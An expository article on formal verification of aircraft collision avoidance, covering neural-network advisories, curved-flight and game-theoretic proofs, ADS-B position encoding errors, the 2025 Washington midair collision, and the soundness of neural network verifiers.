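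The 2019 proofs concern smaller networks than the counterexamples do, and that difference alone would be enough to explain the disagreement. Teuber and colleagues, however, write that earlier work had both proved and disproved the correctness of one VerticalCAS implementation in special cases. Nobody knows whether the smaller networks would pass the 2024 test.

The 2024 test left out "clear of conflict", where Julian and colleagues had found most of their counterexamples. This omission makes the test easier to pass, so it cannot explain why the test found so many faults.

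The cell method and the envelope also assume different pilot behavior. In the cell method, a pilot who gets a climb advisory stops accelerating at the advised speed. The envelope allows for a pilot who climbs faster than advised, so it also rules out climbs that would pass well below the intruder at the advised speed.

The definition of failure probably matters more. The cell method lets later advisories correct earlier ones, while the 2024 test requires every advisory to be safe for as long as the pilot might follow it. In the invented reversal above, the test would count the first advisory as a counterexample even if the network returned to a strengthened climb after one second, which would still leave a gap of about 180 feet. Jeannin and colleagues ran into the same problem with the ACAS X table, where most of the counterexamples disappeared once they took later advisories into account.

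Starting states affect the comparison even among networks of the same size. After "do not climb", Julian and colleagues found 117 counterexamples involving advisories other than "clear of conflict", and after "do not descend" they found 200. Teuber and colleagues found none in either case, probably because they examined only states in which the previous advisory was still safe. That would exclude cases in which a network should have dropped "do not climb" earlier and then chose a bad advisory.

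### Both verdicts from one set of networks

A yearly competition for verification tools shows how much the verdict depends on the starting state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a VerticalCAS benchmark whose networks have five layers of 20 units, the size used in the first 2019 proof. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it, with 25 seconds left and no advisory so far. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, tested two kinds of pilot and agreed on every case.

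| Ownship's initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot uses the middle of the allowed range | Pilot always makes the worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

These violations are not NMACs, because the aircraft will not lose horizontal separation for at least another 15 seconds. They are therefore compatible with the earlier proof that networks of this kind avoid NMACs. In the last row, no controller could have met the specification. Even if the network advises a climb at once and the pilot responds with an upward acceleration of a third of gravity, the most that the benchmark allows, the ownship sinks 37 feet before it levels off, which leaves less than 96 feet of vertical separation.

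### Could a normal encounter reach a counterexample?

Teuber and colleagues allow an encounter to start anywhere in the invariant, whether or not the aircraft could get there by following the networks' advisories. The 2024 study neither follows the same networks forward from 40 seconds nor searches backward from each region of counterexamples, so it doesn't show which counterexamples could occur in flight. Bak and Tran searched backward in this way from collisions when they analyzed the ACAS Xu prototype networks.

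We can trace the invented reversal back by hand. From level flight, a pilot who accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity reaches 25 feet per second in about three seconds and gains 39 feet. So the ownship could have been in level flight at almost the intruder's altitude when it received its first climb advisory, nine seconds before losing horizontal separation. That is physically possible, but the system would have had to issue no advisory for 31 seconds before that, while the intruder approached at the same altitude.

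The smaller 2019 networks never do this in the model with zero slack. The final vertical separation there is always at least 390 feet, and even a strengthened climb from level flight gains only about 310 feet in nine seconds. No such bound exists for the larger networks, and their many counterexamples with "clear of conflict" are a reason not to assume they would have alerted in time.

Real encounters can also begin with an intruder already close, because, as Julian and Kochenderfer point out, a system dealing with several intruders may have to ignore one of them for a while. They tested how starting distance affects the safety of HorizontalCAS by excluding nearby intruders from the starting states. They could prove safety when the closest possible start directly ahead of the ownship was 11,600 feet away, but at 10,000 feet an NMAC was reachable.

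Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, measured how often a controller's choice is decisive. They used a much simpler system of their own, in which a small network controls vertical acceleration and the intruder tries to intercept. About 185,000 cells were critical, meaning that the ownship had to act correctly at once to be sure of escaping. They proved the network safe in 21,400 of these and found counterexamples in over 90 per cent of the others. But in a random sample of encounters, only 9.9 per cent entered a critical cell.

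That figure is somewhat reassuring about the average encounter, but one in ten is still a lot for a system meant to prevent rare accidents, and random samples can miss the worst cases. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. When they analyzed the network, they found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures required particular sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produced.

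## What happens when the aircraft move differently from the model?

If an aircraft moves in a way the model leaves out, the proof no longer applies and the manoeuvre can fail. Earlier studies found a roundabout manoeuvre safe for perpendicular flight paths, but at other angles it can bring two aircraft within ten feet of each other. Researchers have since proved results for curved flight, turning aircraft and intruders that interfere. All of these proofs still limit how the other aircraft can move. Some limit is unavoidable, because a fast and agile enough intruder can force a collision.

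### Instant turns and the roundabout

Many early proposals for keeping aircraft apart used straight flight paths joined by instant changes of heading, which no aircraft can make. The roundabout maneuver replaces some of these instant turns with an arc. When two aircraft come too close, both turn by the same fixed angle, such as 90 degrees, fly half a circle in the same direction, and turn back to their original headings. The maneuver is a research proposal that aims to keep aircraft five miles apart, and it is not part of TCAS II or ACAS X.

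In *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* (2007), Platzer and Clarke tested the roundabout for aircraft approaching from any direction. Their tool approximated the curved motion with simpler functions whose maximum error was known, and reduced that error until it reached an answer. After three refinements, it found a counterexample in which the aircraft were about 0.0016 miles apart. The earlier safety results came from simplified, discrete models and covered only perpendicular paths.

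After a turn through a fixed angle, the two aircraft usually circle around different centres, so the distance between them keeps changing. Platzer and Clarke proposed choosing each aircraft's angle from their relative position. In the version they proved in 2009, both aircraft fly around the same centre c at the same turn rate ω. If their positions are x and y, their velocities d and e are

d = ω(x − c)<sup>⊥</sup> and e = ω(y − c)<sup>⊥</sup>, so d − e = ω(x − y)<sup>⊥</sup>

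The symbol ⊥ rotates a vector by 90 degrees. The relative velocity is therefore always at right angles to the line between the aircraft, and the distance between them stays constant, as it does for two points on a turning wheel. This argument does not require solving the equations of motion, whose solutions contain sines and cosines that generally lead to undecidable arithmetic. If both aircraft leave the circle at the same moment and fly straight, the distance between them can only grow.

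The aircraft still had to turn instantly to enter the circle. In *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers*, Platzer and Clarke replaced this instant turn with a curve. Each aircraft starts at a distance of √3·r from the centre of the roundabout, heading towards it, where r is the roundabout's radius. The aircraft turns right through 60 degrees to reach the circle, then turns left around the centre.

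During the entry curve each aircraft flies πr/3, so together they can get at most 2πr/3 closer. To keep them a distance p apart, the proof requires a starting distance of at least √2(p + 2πr/3), where the √2 comes from a simplification. This requirement excludes many encounters. Two aircraft that are each √3·r from the centre can't be more than 2√3·r apart. With a protected distance of five miles, both conditions can hold only if the radius is at least 14 miles, which puts the aircraft about 49 miles apart at the start. If their directions from the centre differ by less than about 118 degrees, no radius works, which rules out perpendicular crossings. The model stops in such cases, which again counts as safe.

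A less cautious estimate of the distance would cover more encounters, and the theorem allows other entry curves that keep the aircraft apart and reach the circle in a limited time. But the aircraft must still agree on a centre, fly at the same speed and begin each phase at the same time. In the model, they can also switch from a right turn to a left turn without taking time to roll. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a summary from Platzer's research group, describes a later proof for any number of aircraft, including those that arrive unaware that a manoeuvre is under way.

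### An intruder that interferes

Roundabouts depend on cooperation. Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions for ACAS X don't, but they assume that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* replaces this assumption with a hybrid game, a model in which two players make separate decisions while the aircraft move continuously. In the version with an intruder that climbs and descends, a round goes as follows:

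1. The opponent picks any advisory whose safe region includes the present state.
2. The ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration of at most a<sub>max</sub>, without knowing what the intruder will do next.
3. The intruder picks a vertical acceleration below c, and can change it any number of times before the pilot responds.
4. The aircraft fly on for any length of time.

The opponent controls the advisory as well as the intruder, so the result covers every system that issues only safe advisories. By the theorem, the pilot can choose accelerations that avoid an NMAC whatever the opponent does, provided that a<sub>max</sub> ≥ a<sub>lo</sub> + c, where a<sub>lo</sub> is the minimum acceleration towards the advised speed. The pilot accelerates at a<sub>lo</sub> + c until the aircraft are separating vertically at the advised rate, then continues at c in case the intruder follows.

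In the earlier example, a descending ownship is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, with an intruder 10,000 feet ahead and closing at 500 feet per second. If the intruder instead starts 200 feet below the ownship and stays level, and the pilot does the minimum, the aircraft are 520 feet apart vertically when they come within 500 feet horizontally, after 19 seconds. But if the intruder accelerates upwards at 3 feet per second squared, the vertical gap at that moment is only 22 feet. The winning strategy restores the 520 feet, but by then the ownship is climbing at about 4,900 feet per minute, more than three times the advised rate. The model limits vertical acceleration but not vertical speed, so the strategy may require a climb that the aircraft can't fly.

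In this respect the new guarantee is weaker than the old one. The 2015 theorem covers every pilot who obeys the advisory, whereas the game theorem proves only that a safe response exists. The pilot in the example obeyed the displayed instruction and still had an NMAC. Pilots would get the benefit of the game theorem only if the system displayed a climb rate that changed with the intruder's, or if an autopilot flew the strategy.

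Another version of the game lets the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a fixed maximum, for example by turning. The intruder can't turn back to chase the ownship, and it doesn't change its vertical speed. The advisory must be safe for every closing speed in the range.

The table shows how these freedoms change the safe region in the encounter above, assuming the intruder starts in level flight. It gives the greatest starting height of the intruder above the ownship for which the climb advisory is safe. Accelerations are in feet per second squared.

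| What the intruder can do | Ownship's acceleration | Greatest safe height |
|---|---|---|
| Fly straight, closing at 500 feet per second | 8.05 | 220 feet |
| Accelerate vertically at up to 3 | 11.05 | 220 feet |
| Accelerate vertically at up to 3 | 8.05 | 127 feet |
| Close at anything from 0 to 800 feet per second | 8.05 | 42 feet |

The formula for the safe region uses relative heights and speeds, so it doesn't change when the intruder manoeuvres vertically. Such manoeuvres shrink the region only if the ownship has no acceleration to spare. A variable closing speed always shrinks the region, since the intruder might arrive after 11.9 seconds instead of 19, before the ownship has climbed far.

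The last version of the game allows later advisories to correct earlier ones. Its safe region requires a follow-up advisory to exist, which closes the gap in Jeannin and colleagues' 2016 "safeable" model. But the formula lets the follow-up advisory have any target speed, while the strongest ACAS X advisory targets 2,500 feet per minute. This version covers vertical manoeuvres by the intruder but not horizontal ones. The paper proves that the regions are safe but doesn't compare them with a score table, so it doesn't show how often ACAS X would meet the stricter conditions.

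### Aircraft that turn and accelerate

In these games, the ownship never turns. The 2017 method of Kouskoulas and colleagues lets both aircraft turn and accelerate by treating horizontal and vertical motion separately. It first finds every period in which the aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other horizontally, then calculates the highest and lowest altitudes each could reach during those periods. If the two altitude ranges are always more than 100 feet apart, there can be no NMAC.

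In one of their examples, two aircraft fly along circles that cross, and a horizontal conflict is possible from 11.2 to 20.7 seconds and again from 43.5 to 53 seconds. To illustrate the vertical step for the first period, suppose both aircraft start level at the same altitude. The ownship accelerates upward at 0.25 g or more until it is climbing at 25 feet per second or more. The intruder accelerates upward at no more than 3 feet per second squared and climbs at no more than 10 feet per second. After 11.2 seconds they are at least 146 feet apart vertically, and the gap keeps growing, so the first period is safe. But if uncertainty about the turns meant the period could begin at 8 seconds, the guaranteed gap would be only 98 feet, and the proof would fail.

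*Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues, 2022) calculates when an aircraft could reach a given point if it turns along an arc and then flies straight. The turn radius, final heading and speed can each be anything within a known range, and the speed can vary throughout. For a point 16,000 feet ahead of an aircraft and 8,000 feet to its left, the shortest possible path is the straight-line distance of 17,889 feet, and the longest is a single arc of 18,546 feet. At 400 to 500 feet per second, the aircraft could take anywhere from 35.8 to 46.4 seconds to arrive. The method repeats this calculation across the whole area where the two aircraft could meet, and either rules out a horizontal conflict or gives a safe estimate of when and where one could happen. Its library of computer-checked proofs has about 40,000 lines.

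The 2017 method needs the sequence and timing of both aircraft's vertical manoeuvres in advance. That is reasonable for testing a particular pair of advisories, but it doesn't protect against an intruder that departs from the sequence. The hybrid games make no assumption about the sequence, though they restrict the aircraft's motion more.

The proofs are less developed for turn advisories, like those of ACAS Xu. In *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* (2019), Adler and Jeannin derived a safe region for an ownship that turns through a set angle of less than 90 degrees and then flies straight. They assumed that the ownship enters the turn immediately and keeps a constant speed, and that the intruder is stationary, like a hovering drone or a fixed obstacle. ACAS Xu's turn advisories specify a rate of turn but no final angle, so the theorem doesn't directly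 apply to them. Adler and Jeannin had proved that their general description of the region was safe, but had not finished proving it equivalent to the explicit formula needed for fast checks.

### The limit that no controller removes

No collision avoidance system can guarantee safety against an intruder whose movements have no limits. The paper on hybrid games points out that an ownship can't always escape an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable. It also can't always escape an equally manoeuvrable intruder that starts close by.

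Suppose two drones are flying head-on at the same altitude. Each flies at 200 feet per second and can turn at most 3 degrees per second, so its smallest turning circle has a radius of 3,820 feet. If the intruder mirrors the ownship's movements across a line halfway between them, at right angles to their paths, the distance between them is always twice the ownship's distance from the line. When they start 8,000 feet apart, the ownship is 4,000 feet from the line, and even its sharpest turn takes it 3,820 feet closer. The drones therefore come within 360 feet of each other, whichever way the ownship turns.

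If the aircraft started 9,000 feet apart, the ownship could turn around with 1,360 feet to spare and fly away, and an equally fast intruder would never catch up. A faster intruder would catch up, and if it can also turn as tightly as the ownship, it can follow the ownship's exact track. At 250 feet per second, such an intruder gains 50 feet every second, so if it starts 10,500 feet behind, it comes within 500 feet after 200 seconds, whatever turns the ownship makes.

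Climbing doesn't help an aircraft avoid an intruder that can climb after it. Pilots don't chase other aircraft like this, but a worst-case proof covers every motion the model allows, so the model has to exclude such pursuits. The HorizontalCAS proof had this problem when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

### The price of a wider guarantee

Allowing the intruder more freedom makes a proof apply to more real encounters, but the system then has to alert earlier. In the earlier example, suppose the intruder is 200 feet above the descending ownship and closing at 500 feet per second. If the intruder is certain to fly straight, the ownship must begin climbing 18 seconds before the two are within 500 feet horizontally. If the intruder might speed up to 800 feet per second, the ownship must begin climbing 29 seconds before, even if the intruder never speeds up. Alerting earlier would add many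 unnecessary alerts, and pilots who get too many may start to ignore them.

Approximations in a proof add more false alarms. In 2014, Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues, in *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems*, proved a monitor that rejects any turn it can't show to be safe. When both aircraft fly straight, it requires their closest distance to exceed

p(v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>)/v<sub>rel</sub>

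where p is the protected distance, v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the two speeds, and v<sub>rel</sub> is the relative speed. For two aircraft flying head-on, v<sub>rel</sub> is the sum of their speeds, so the requirement is exactly p. But suppose one aircraft overtakes another on a parallel track, at 800 feet per second against 700. With a protected distance of 500 feet, the monitor requires 500 × 1,500/100 = 7,500 feet. It would reject a harmless pass at 7,000 feet. Each further intruder removes more of the permitted turns, until the ownship may be "trapped", with no turn that the monitor can prove safe.

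Ghorbal and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out sufficiently unlikely events and limiting their total probability to some number Δ. The proof then applies with a probability of at least 1 − Δ. But Δ has to be very small. If a proof relied on three limits, and real aircraft broke each of them in one encounter in 1,000, it could leave out up to 30 encounters in 10,000. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's simulations had only about 2.5 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, so all of them could be among the cases left out.

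## Is the traffic data as accurate as the proofs assume?

Most of the proofs described so far treat the intruder's position as exact, but real traffic data is not always that accurate. NASA researchers found that the published rules for decoding an aircraft's broadcast position allowed errors of about 360 nautical miles, even when the calculations involved no rounding. After a fatal collision near a Washington airport in January 2025, investigators found that an altimeter can be wrong by more than 100 feet even when every part of it is within tolerance. About a month after the collision, aircraft near the same airport received false resolution advisories.

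### Fitting a position into 35 bits

An ADS-B broadcast has 35 bits for latitude and longitude. If aircraft sent each coordinate as a plain 17-bit number, the position would be accurate only to about 300 metres. The ADS-B standard prescribes Compact Position Reporting (CPR), an encoding that improves this to about 5 metres by omitting the part of the position that the receiver can compute.

CPR divides latitude into zones of 6 degrees, or about 360 nautical miles, and each zone into 2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072 bins about 5 metres wide. The aircraft sends the number of its bin but not its zone. Longitude works the same way, except that the number of zones falls from 59 at the equator to one near the poles, which keeps their width in miles roughly constant.

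If D is the size of a zone, the aircraft sends the number

Y = ⌊2<sup>17</sup> · (lat mod D)/D + ½⌋ mod 2<sup>17</sup>

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so adding ½ first rounds to the nearest whole number. If the result is 131,072, which doesn't fit into 17 bits, the aircraft sends 0. That is correct because the top of one zone is the bottom of the next.

This number matches one latitude in every zone. In local decoding, the receiver already has a reference position near the aircraft, such as the last one it decoded, and picks the matching latitude closest to that reference:

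j = ⌊ref/D⌋ + ⌊½ + (ref mod D)/D − Y/2<sup>17</sup>⌋

decoded latitude = D · (j + Y/2<sup>17</sup>)

The standard required the aircraft to be within half a zone of the reference, which looks sufficient because the matching latitudes are a whole zone apart.

### A gap of half a bin

In *A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (2017), Dutle, Moscato and colleagues analysed this requirement with the theorem prover PVS and found it insufficient. In their counterexample, the aircraft is at latitude 5.99999997765° and the reference is at 2.99999998882°, just under 3 degrees apart, as the standard requires.

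| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position within its zone | 5.99999997765 / 6 | 0.99999999627 |
| Nearest bin | 131,072 × 0.99999999627, rounded | 131,072 |
| Number sent | 131,072 mod 131,072 | 0 |
| Receiver's choice of zone | ⌊0.49999999814⌋ + ⌊½ + 0.49999999814 − 0⌋ | 0 |
| Decoded latitude | 6 × (0 + 0) | 0° |

The number 0 matches latitudes 0°, 6°, 12° and so on, and the aircraft is 2.5 millimetres from 6°. But the reference is very slightly closer to 0° than to 6°, so the receiver places the aircraft on the equator, about 360 nautical miles too far south. The error is possible because the requirement limits the distance from the reference to the aircraft, while the decoder depends on the distance from the reference to the centre of the aircraft's bin, which can be half a bin farther away.

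Dutle and colleagues therefore tightened the requirement to half a zone minus half a bin:

|lat − ref| < D/2 − D/2<sup>18</sup>

Under this condition, the centre of the aircraft's bin is always the only matching latitude within half a zone of the reference. The team proved in PVS that the decoded latitude is then within half a bin (about 2.5 metres) of the true one, and proved the corresponding result for longitude.

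Local decoding rarely gets near this 180-mile limit. If the last decoded position is a few seconds old, the aircraft has moved only about a mile since then.

The margin is much smaller when the receiver has no reference, for instance when an aircraft first comes into range. For this case, aircraft send positions in two formats, an "even" one with 60 latitude zones around the globe and an "odd" one with 59. The zone boundaries of the two formats coincide at the equator and drift apart by about a tenth of a degree per zone, so a pair of bin numbers reveals the zone:

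j = ⌊(59 · Y<sub>even</sub> − 60 · Y<sub>odd</sub>)/2<sup>17</sup> + ½⌋

The aircraft moves between the two messages, and the standard allowed it to move by up to half the difference in zone size, about 3 nautical miles. In another counterexample, the aircraft sends an even message from latitude 30.4576247° (bin 9,997) and an odd one from 30.5084717° (bin 0). Since 59 × 9,997 is 589,823, one less than the 589,824 needed for zone 5, the receiver picks zone 4 and again places the aircraft about 6 degrees too far south. The team proved that reducing the permitted movement by one odd bin, about 5 metres, prevents this error.

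The standard enforces the limit indirectly, by requiring both messages to arrive within ten seconds and assuming a maximum speed. An aircraft would have to fly at about 1,100 knots to cover 3 nautical miles in that time, so airliners stay well inside the limit. Dutle and colleagues note that hypersonic and suborbital craft might exceed it. They suggest waiting for three alternating messages and checking that the bin numbers in the first and last differ by less than 1,000, which is a more direct test of how far the aircraft has moved.

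Pilots and manufacturers had reported wrong positions before this analysis. The flawed requirements probably explain few of those reports, because they cause errors only under narrow conditions. Rounding in the receiver's or transmitter's computer is a more likely cause.

### Rounding errors of 1,500 nautical miles

Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (2018), give the example of an aircraft at latitude −77.368° and longitude 180°. Single precision, a 32-bit number format, can store that latitude to within half a metre. But a standard single-precision implementation of the algorithm recovers a position about 1,500 nautical miles away, roughly the distance straight across the South Pole to the same latitude on the other side.

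The calculation is this sensitive because CPR repeatedly rounds down. Suppose the exact result of one step is 1, but the computer gets 0.999999. Rounding down then gives 0 instead of 1. If this number identifies a zone, the position is wrong by a whole zone.

Dutle and colleagues tried a straightforward single-precision version on test values from the standard. It got 162 of 232 encodings wrong, 46 of 116 local decodings, and 28 of 116 decodings without a reference. Many of these errors may be harmless, since an encoding counts as wrong if it is off by a single bin. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, does far better. When the team used it to run the standard's formula for encoding latitude on about 4.3 billion inputs, the result was off by one bin 27,259 times and otherwise correct.

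Titolo and colleagues rewrote the formulas to remove even these errors. Their program takes the position as a whole number between 0 and 2<sup>32</sup> − 1 that represents a fraction of a full circle. To encode the position, it multiplies this number by the number of zones, adds a constant, and multiplies by powers of two, which only shifts the binary point. The largest product has 38 binary digits, and double precision stores whole numbers of up to 53 binary digits exactly. The program therefore has no rounding error when it reaches the step that rounds down.

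The team proved in PVS that the new formulas are mathematically equal to those in the standard. They then checked the C program with Frama-C, which turns annotated C code into mathematical conditions, and two automatic provers. The encoding has no rounding error, and the decoded position is at most half a bin from the exact result. The theorem about the tightened requirement therefore also holds for the C code.

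In *Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (2021), Dutle, Moscato and colleagues added a second program that uses only 32-bit whole numbers. They also extended the proof to all four types of position message, including those that aircraft send on the ground. Both programs became reference implementations in the revised ADS-B standard, DO-260C/ED-102B, according to NASA's project page *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*.

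The proof is unusually complete, running from the definition in the standard to C code that manufacturers can use. It doesn't change the transponders already in service, though, and it depends on the tools used to produce it. One of the automatic provers, Alt-Ergo, produces no certificate for another program to check, and nobody has fully verified the part of Frama-C that generates the conditions to be proved. Titolo and colleagues argue that this risk is small because the program is simple, with no loops or pointers.

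The theorem also assumes that the aircraft's own position is exact. ADS-B positions come from satellite navigation. Jamming can leave an aircraft with no position to broadcast, and spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates the satellites, can give it a false one. If the satellite receiver's position is wrong, correct CPR code will still encode it. TCAS II measures distances by radio, without satellites, so comparing those distances with broadcast positions can expose some false ones.

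### An altimeter within tolerance

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reports that the helicopter's crew probably saw an altitude reading about 100 feet too low.

Investigators found no sign that the altimeter had malfunctioned. A barometric altimeter calculates altitude from air pressure, and the rules permit several kinds of error, some from the instrument itself and others from airflow and rotor downwash disturbing the pressure around the aircraft. Together, these errors can exceed 100 feet even if each one is within its limit. The same tolerances apply to civil aircraft. Disturbed pressure can also affect the altitude that a transponder reports to other aircraft.

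An error of 100 feet is as large as the vertical limit that defines an NMAC. In the earlier example of a descending ownship with an intruder 10,000 feet ahead, a climb advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 220 feet above. Suppose the system receives data that puts the intruder 200 feet above when it is actually 300 feet above. A pilot who climbs only as much as the advisory requires has climbed 320 feet by the time the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, which leaves a vertical gap of 20 feet.

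The helicopter's transponder also had two faults. A bad solder joint, present since manufacture, made it send the wrong aircraft address, and incorrect settings stopped it from broadcasting ADS-B. Homendy concludes that neither fault contributed to the accident, because no other aircraft nearby was using that address and the jet's TCAS II could not use ADS-B. Two aircraft with the same address could be dangerous in other circumstances, because TCAS II relies on addresses to coordinate advisories.

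Even accurate data becomes slightly out of date between replies, so TCAS II has to project an intruder's motion forward. If an intruder starts to accelerate vertically at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity just after a reply, it will be 100 feet from its projected altitude when the next reply comes five seconds later. At the one-second interval used for greater threats, the same manoeuvre causes an error of only 4 feet.

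### False alerts near Washington

In the first week of March 2025, TCAS issued ten false resolution advisories to commercial and Coast Guard aircraft near Reagan National, and pilots made three go-arounds, abandoning the landing and climbing away, according to a letter by two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) based on an FAA briefing. Hoag and Sirigu's *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis from the aircraft-tracking company Aireon, reports several advisories on March 1 alone, in an area that normally has fewer than three a month.

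According to the letter, the FAA traced the false alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for particular radio frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring ones, and concluded that the Secret Service had not kept to those terms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* records that the FAA's acting head confirmed at a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had tested counter-drone equipment in the band TCAS uses, despite FAA warnings. But the magazine *Flying* reported that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the Washington area on March 1.

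Researchers have also demonstrated radio attacks on TCAS. OPSGROUP, an association for flight operators, reported that in January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency published an alert about two weaknesses in the system.

A proof that allows for position error doesn't cover events like these. It assumes a limit on how far a real intruder can be from its reported position, but a false signal may not correspond to any aircraft. The system could then issue an advisory that is provably safe for the reported encounter but sends the ownship towards real traffic.

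### What a proof can do with a known error limit

A proof can allow for sensor error if the error has a known limit. If the reported difference in altitude can be wrong by up to e feet, the safe-region formula must require a vertical separation of 100 + e feet instead of 100. In the example above, the climb advisory is then provably safe only if the intruder appears less than 220 − e feet above the ownship. This limit falls to 120 feet if the error can reach 100 feet, and to 20 feet if both aircraft's altitudes can be wrong by 100 feet in opposite directions.

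A proof about a neural network can also fail when it allows for error, as the HorizontalCAS proof did with position errors of 5 per cent.

Many models of sensor error set no limit on how large the error can be. In *Uncertainty quantification on state-based conflict detection and resolution algorithms*, Fazlur Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2026) study drones whose position and velocity errors follow a normal distribution. The drones' software reports a conflict if straight-line flight would bring the intruder within 50 metres during the next 15 seconds. When the intruder is exactly 15 seconds from coming that close, the software detects the conflict in less than half of cases. Noise makes the estimated time too long in about half of cases, and in some of the others it makes the predicted miss distance look safe.

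The software repeats the check as the drones approach. If p<sub>t</sub> is the probability of detecting the conflict at time t, Fazlur Rahman and colleagues calculate the probability of missing it every time as

Π<sub>t</sub> (1 − p<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose each check detects 70 per cent of conflicts. If the errors at different times are independent, five checks in a row miss only 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.24 per cent, of conflicts. But an altimeter that reads 100 feet low will probably still read about 100 feet low a second later. If neither the error nor the relevant geometry changes, all five checks give the same answer and 30 per cent of conflicts go undetected.

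The choice of manoeuvre also affects how much harm the noise does. Fazlur Rahman and colleagues compared a method that makes the smallest velocity change needed to avoid the protected zone with one that tries to maximize the distance at the closest point. The second method prevented more intrusions, especially when the drones' relative speed was low.

A proof could ignore errors beyond some point in the normal distribution. A limit of four standard deviations would leave out about one reading in 16,000, and a limit of six about one in 500 million. These figures hold only if the errors are normally distributed. A transponder with the wrong settings or a transmitter on the wrong frequency can cause failures unrelated to the sensor's usual noise, so measuring that noise more carefully won't show how often such failures happen.

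### Who guarantees the limit?

A proof that relies on an error limit applies only if people and procedures keep the error within that limit. Near Washington, nobody had compared the altimeter tolerances with the space between the aircraft. The helicopter route had a ceiling of 200 feet, and a helicopter at that height over the river's eastern shore had about 75 feet of vertical separation from an aircraft landing on runway 33. This was less than the permitted altimeter error, even before counting the 100 feet by which pilots may stray from their intended altitude. Of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

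Routine checks would not have revealed the whole altimeter error. Before a flight, pilots compare the altimeter with the airfield's known elevation, but the main rotor is not yet turning, so the check misses any error caused by its downwash. The manufacturer's flight tests had shown that fitting external supports for fuel tanks increased the altimeter error, but the Army's operating manual had no correction for them. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the Army's failure to make pilots aware of the altimeters' error tolerances among the causes of the accident.

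Homendy told the Senate hearing that FAA ground stations had received no ADS-B data from the helicopter for 730 days. Eight other helicopters of the same model in its battalion were also not transmitting, even with ADS-B switched on, and five started again after the NTSB raised the problem. A check after installation should have caught the fault in the accident helicopter's transponder settings, but the Army had no procedure for repeating that check. The NTSB has now recommended a check at least once a year, which would still allow a transponder to stop broadcasting for months before anyone noticed.

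## Does the running code compute the function that was verified?

The running code usually does not compute exactly the function that was verified, because most proofs about neural networks treat weights and scores as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at almost every step. For small avionics networks, the difference probably matters little. The most dramatic failures come from networks that researchers designed to fail, and there is no known example of ordinary rounding changing an ACAS Xu network's advisory.

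A proof can mislead here in two ways. The verifier may be wrong about the mathematical network, for instance by reporting a false property as proved, and a better verifier fixes this. But a better verifier does not help if the program on the aircraft computes something slightly different from the correctly verified network.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

Verifiers such as Reluplex round numbers too, which can make them unsound. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this with a network designed to trigger numerical errors in the verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity repeated the attack on newer tools. It succeeded against three of the eight verifier configurations that completed the test, all of which rely on numerical optimization.

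Wrong answers also occur without an attacker. In the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, the organizers did not know the right answer to most questions. When tools disagreed, a tool that reported a violation had to supply an input as a counterexample, and the organizers ran the network on it. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice because some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The second scoring also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth.

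| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples, strict rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as unsound, so its errors are expected. The other tools have 51 more errors under the tolerant rule than under the strict one, and the totals imply that all 51 are "holds" verdicts that the strict rule accepted. Neither column measures unsoundness exactly, because the strict rule can reject a counterexample that is real on other hardware, and the tolerant rule can penalize a tool for correctly proving a property that holds by less than a millionth.

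Comparing tools also won't expose an error if they all miss the same counterexample, so two of the competition's benchmarks have known answers. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find, so a "holds" verdict on one of them probably means the tool has a bug. SAT ReLU contains networks built from 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution.

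### Certificates that a simple program can check

Instead of verifying the verifier, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls close to infeasible for a mature tool, developers can have it output evidence that a much simpler program can check. If a property fails, the evidence is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If the property holds, the evidence is a certificate that no counterexample exists.

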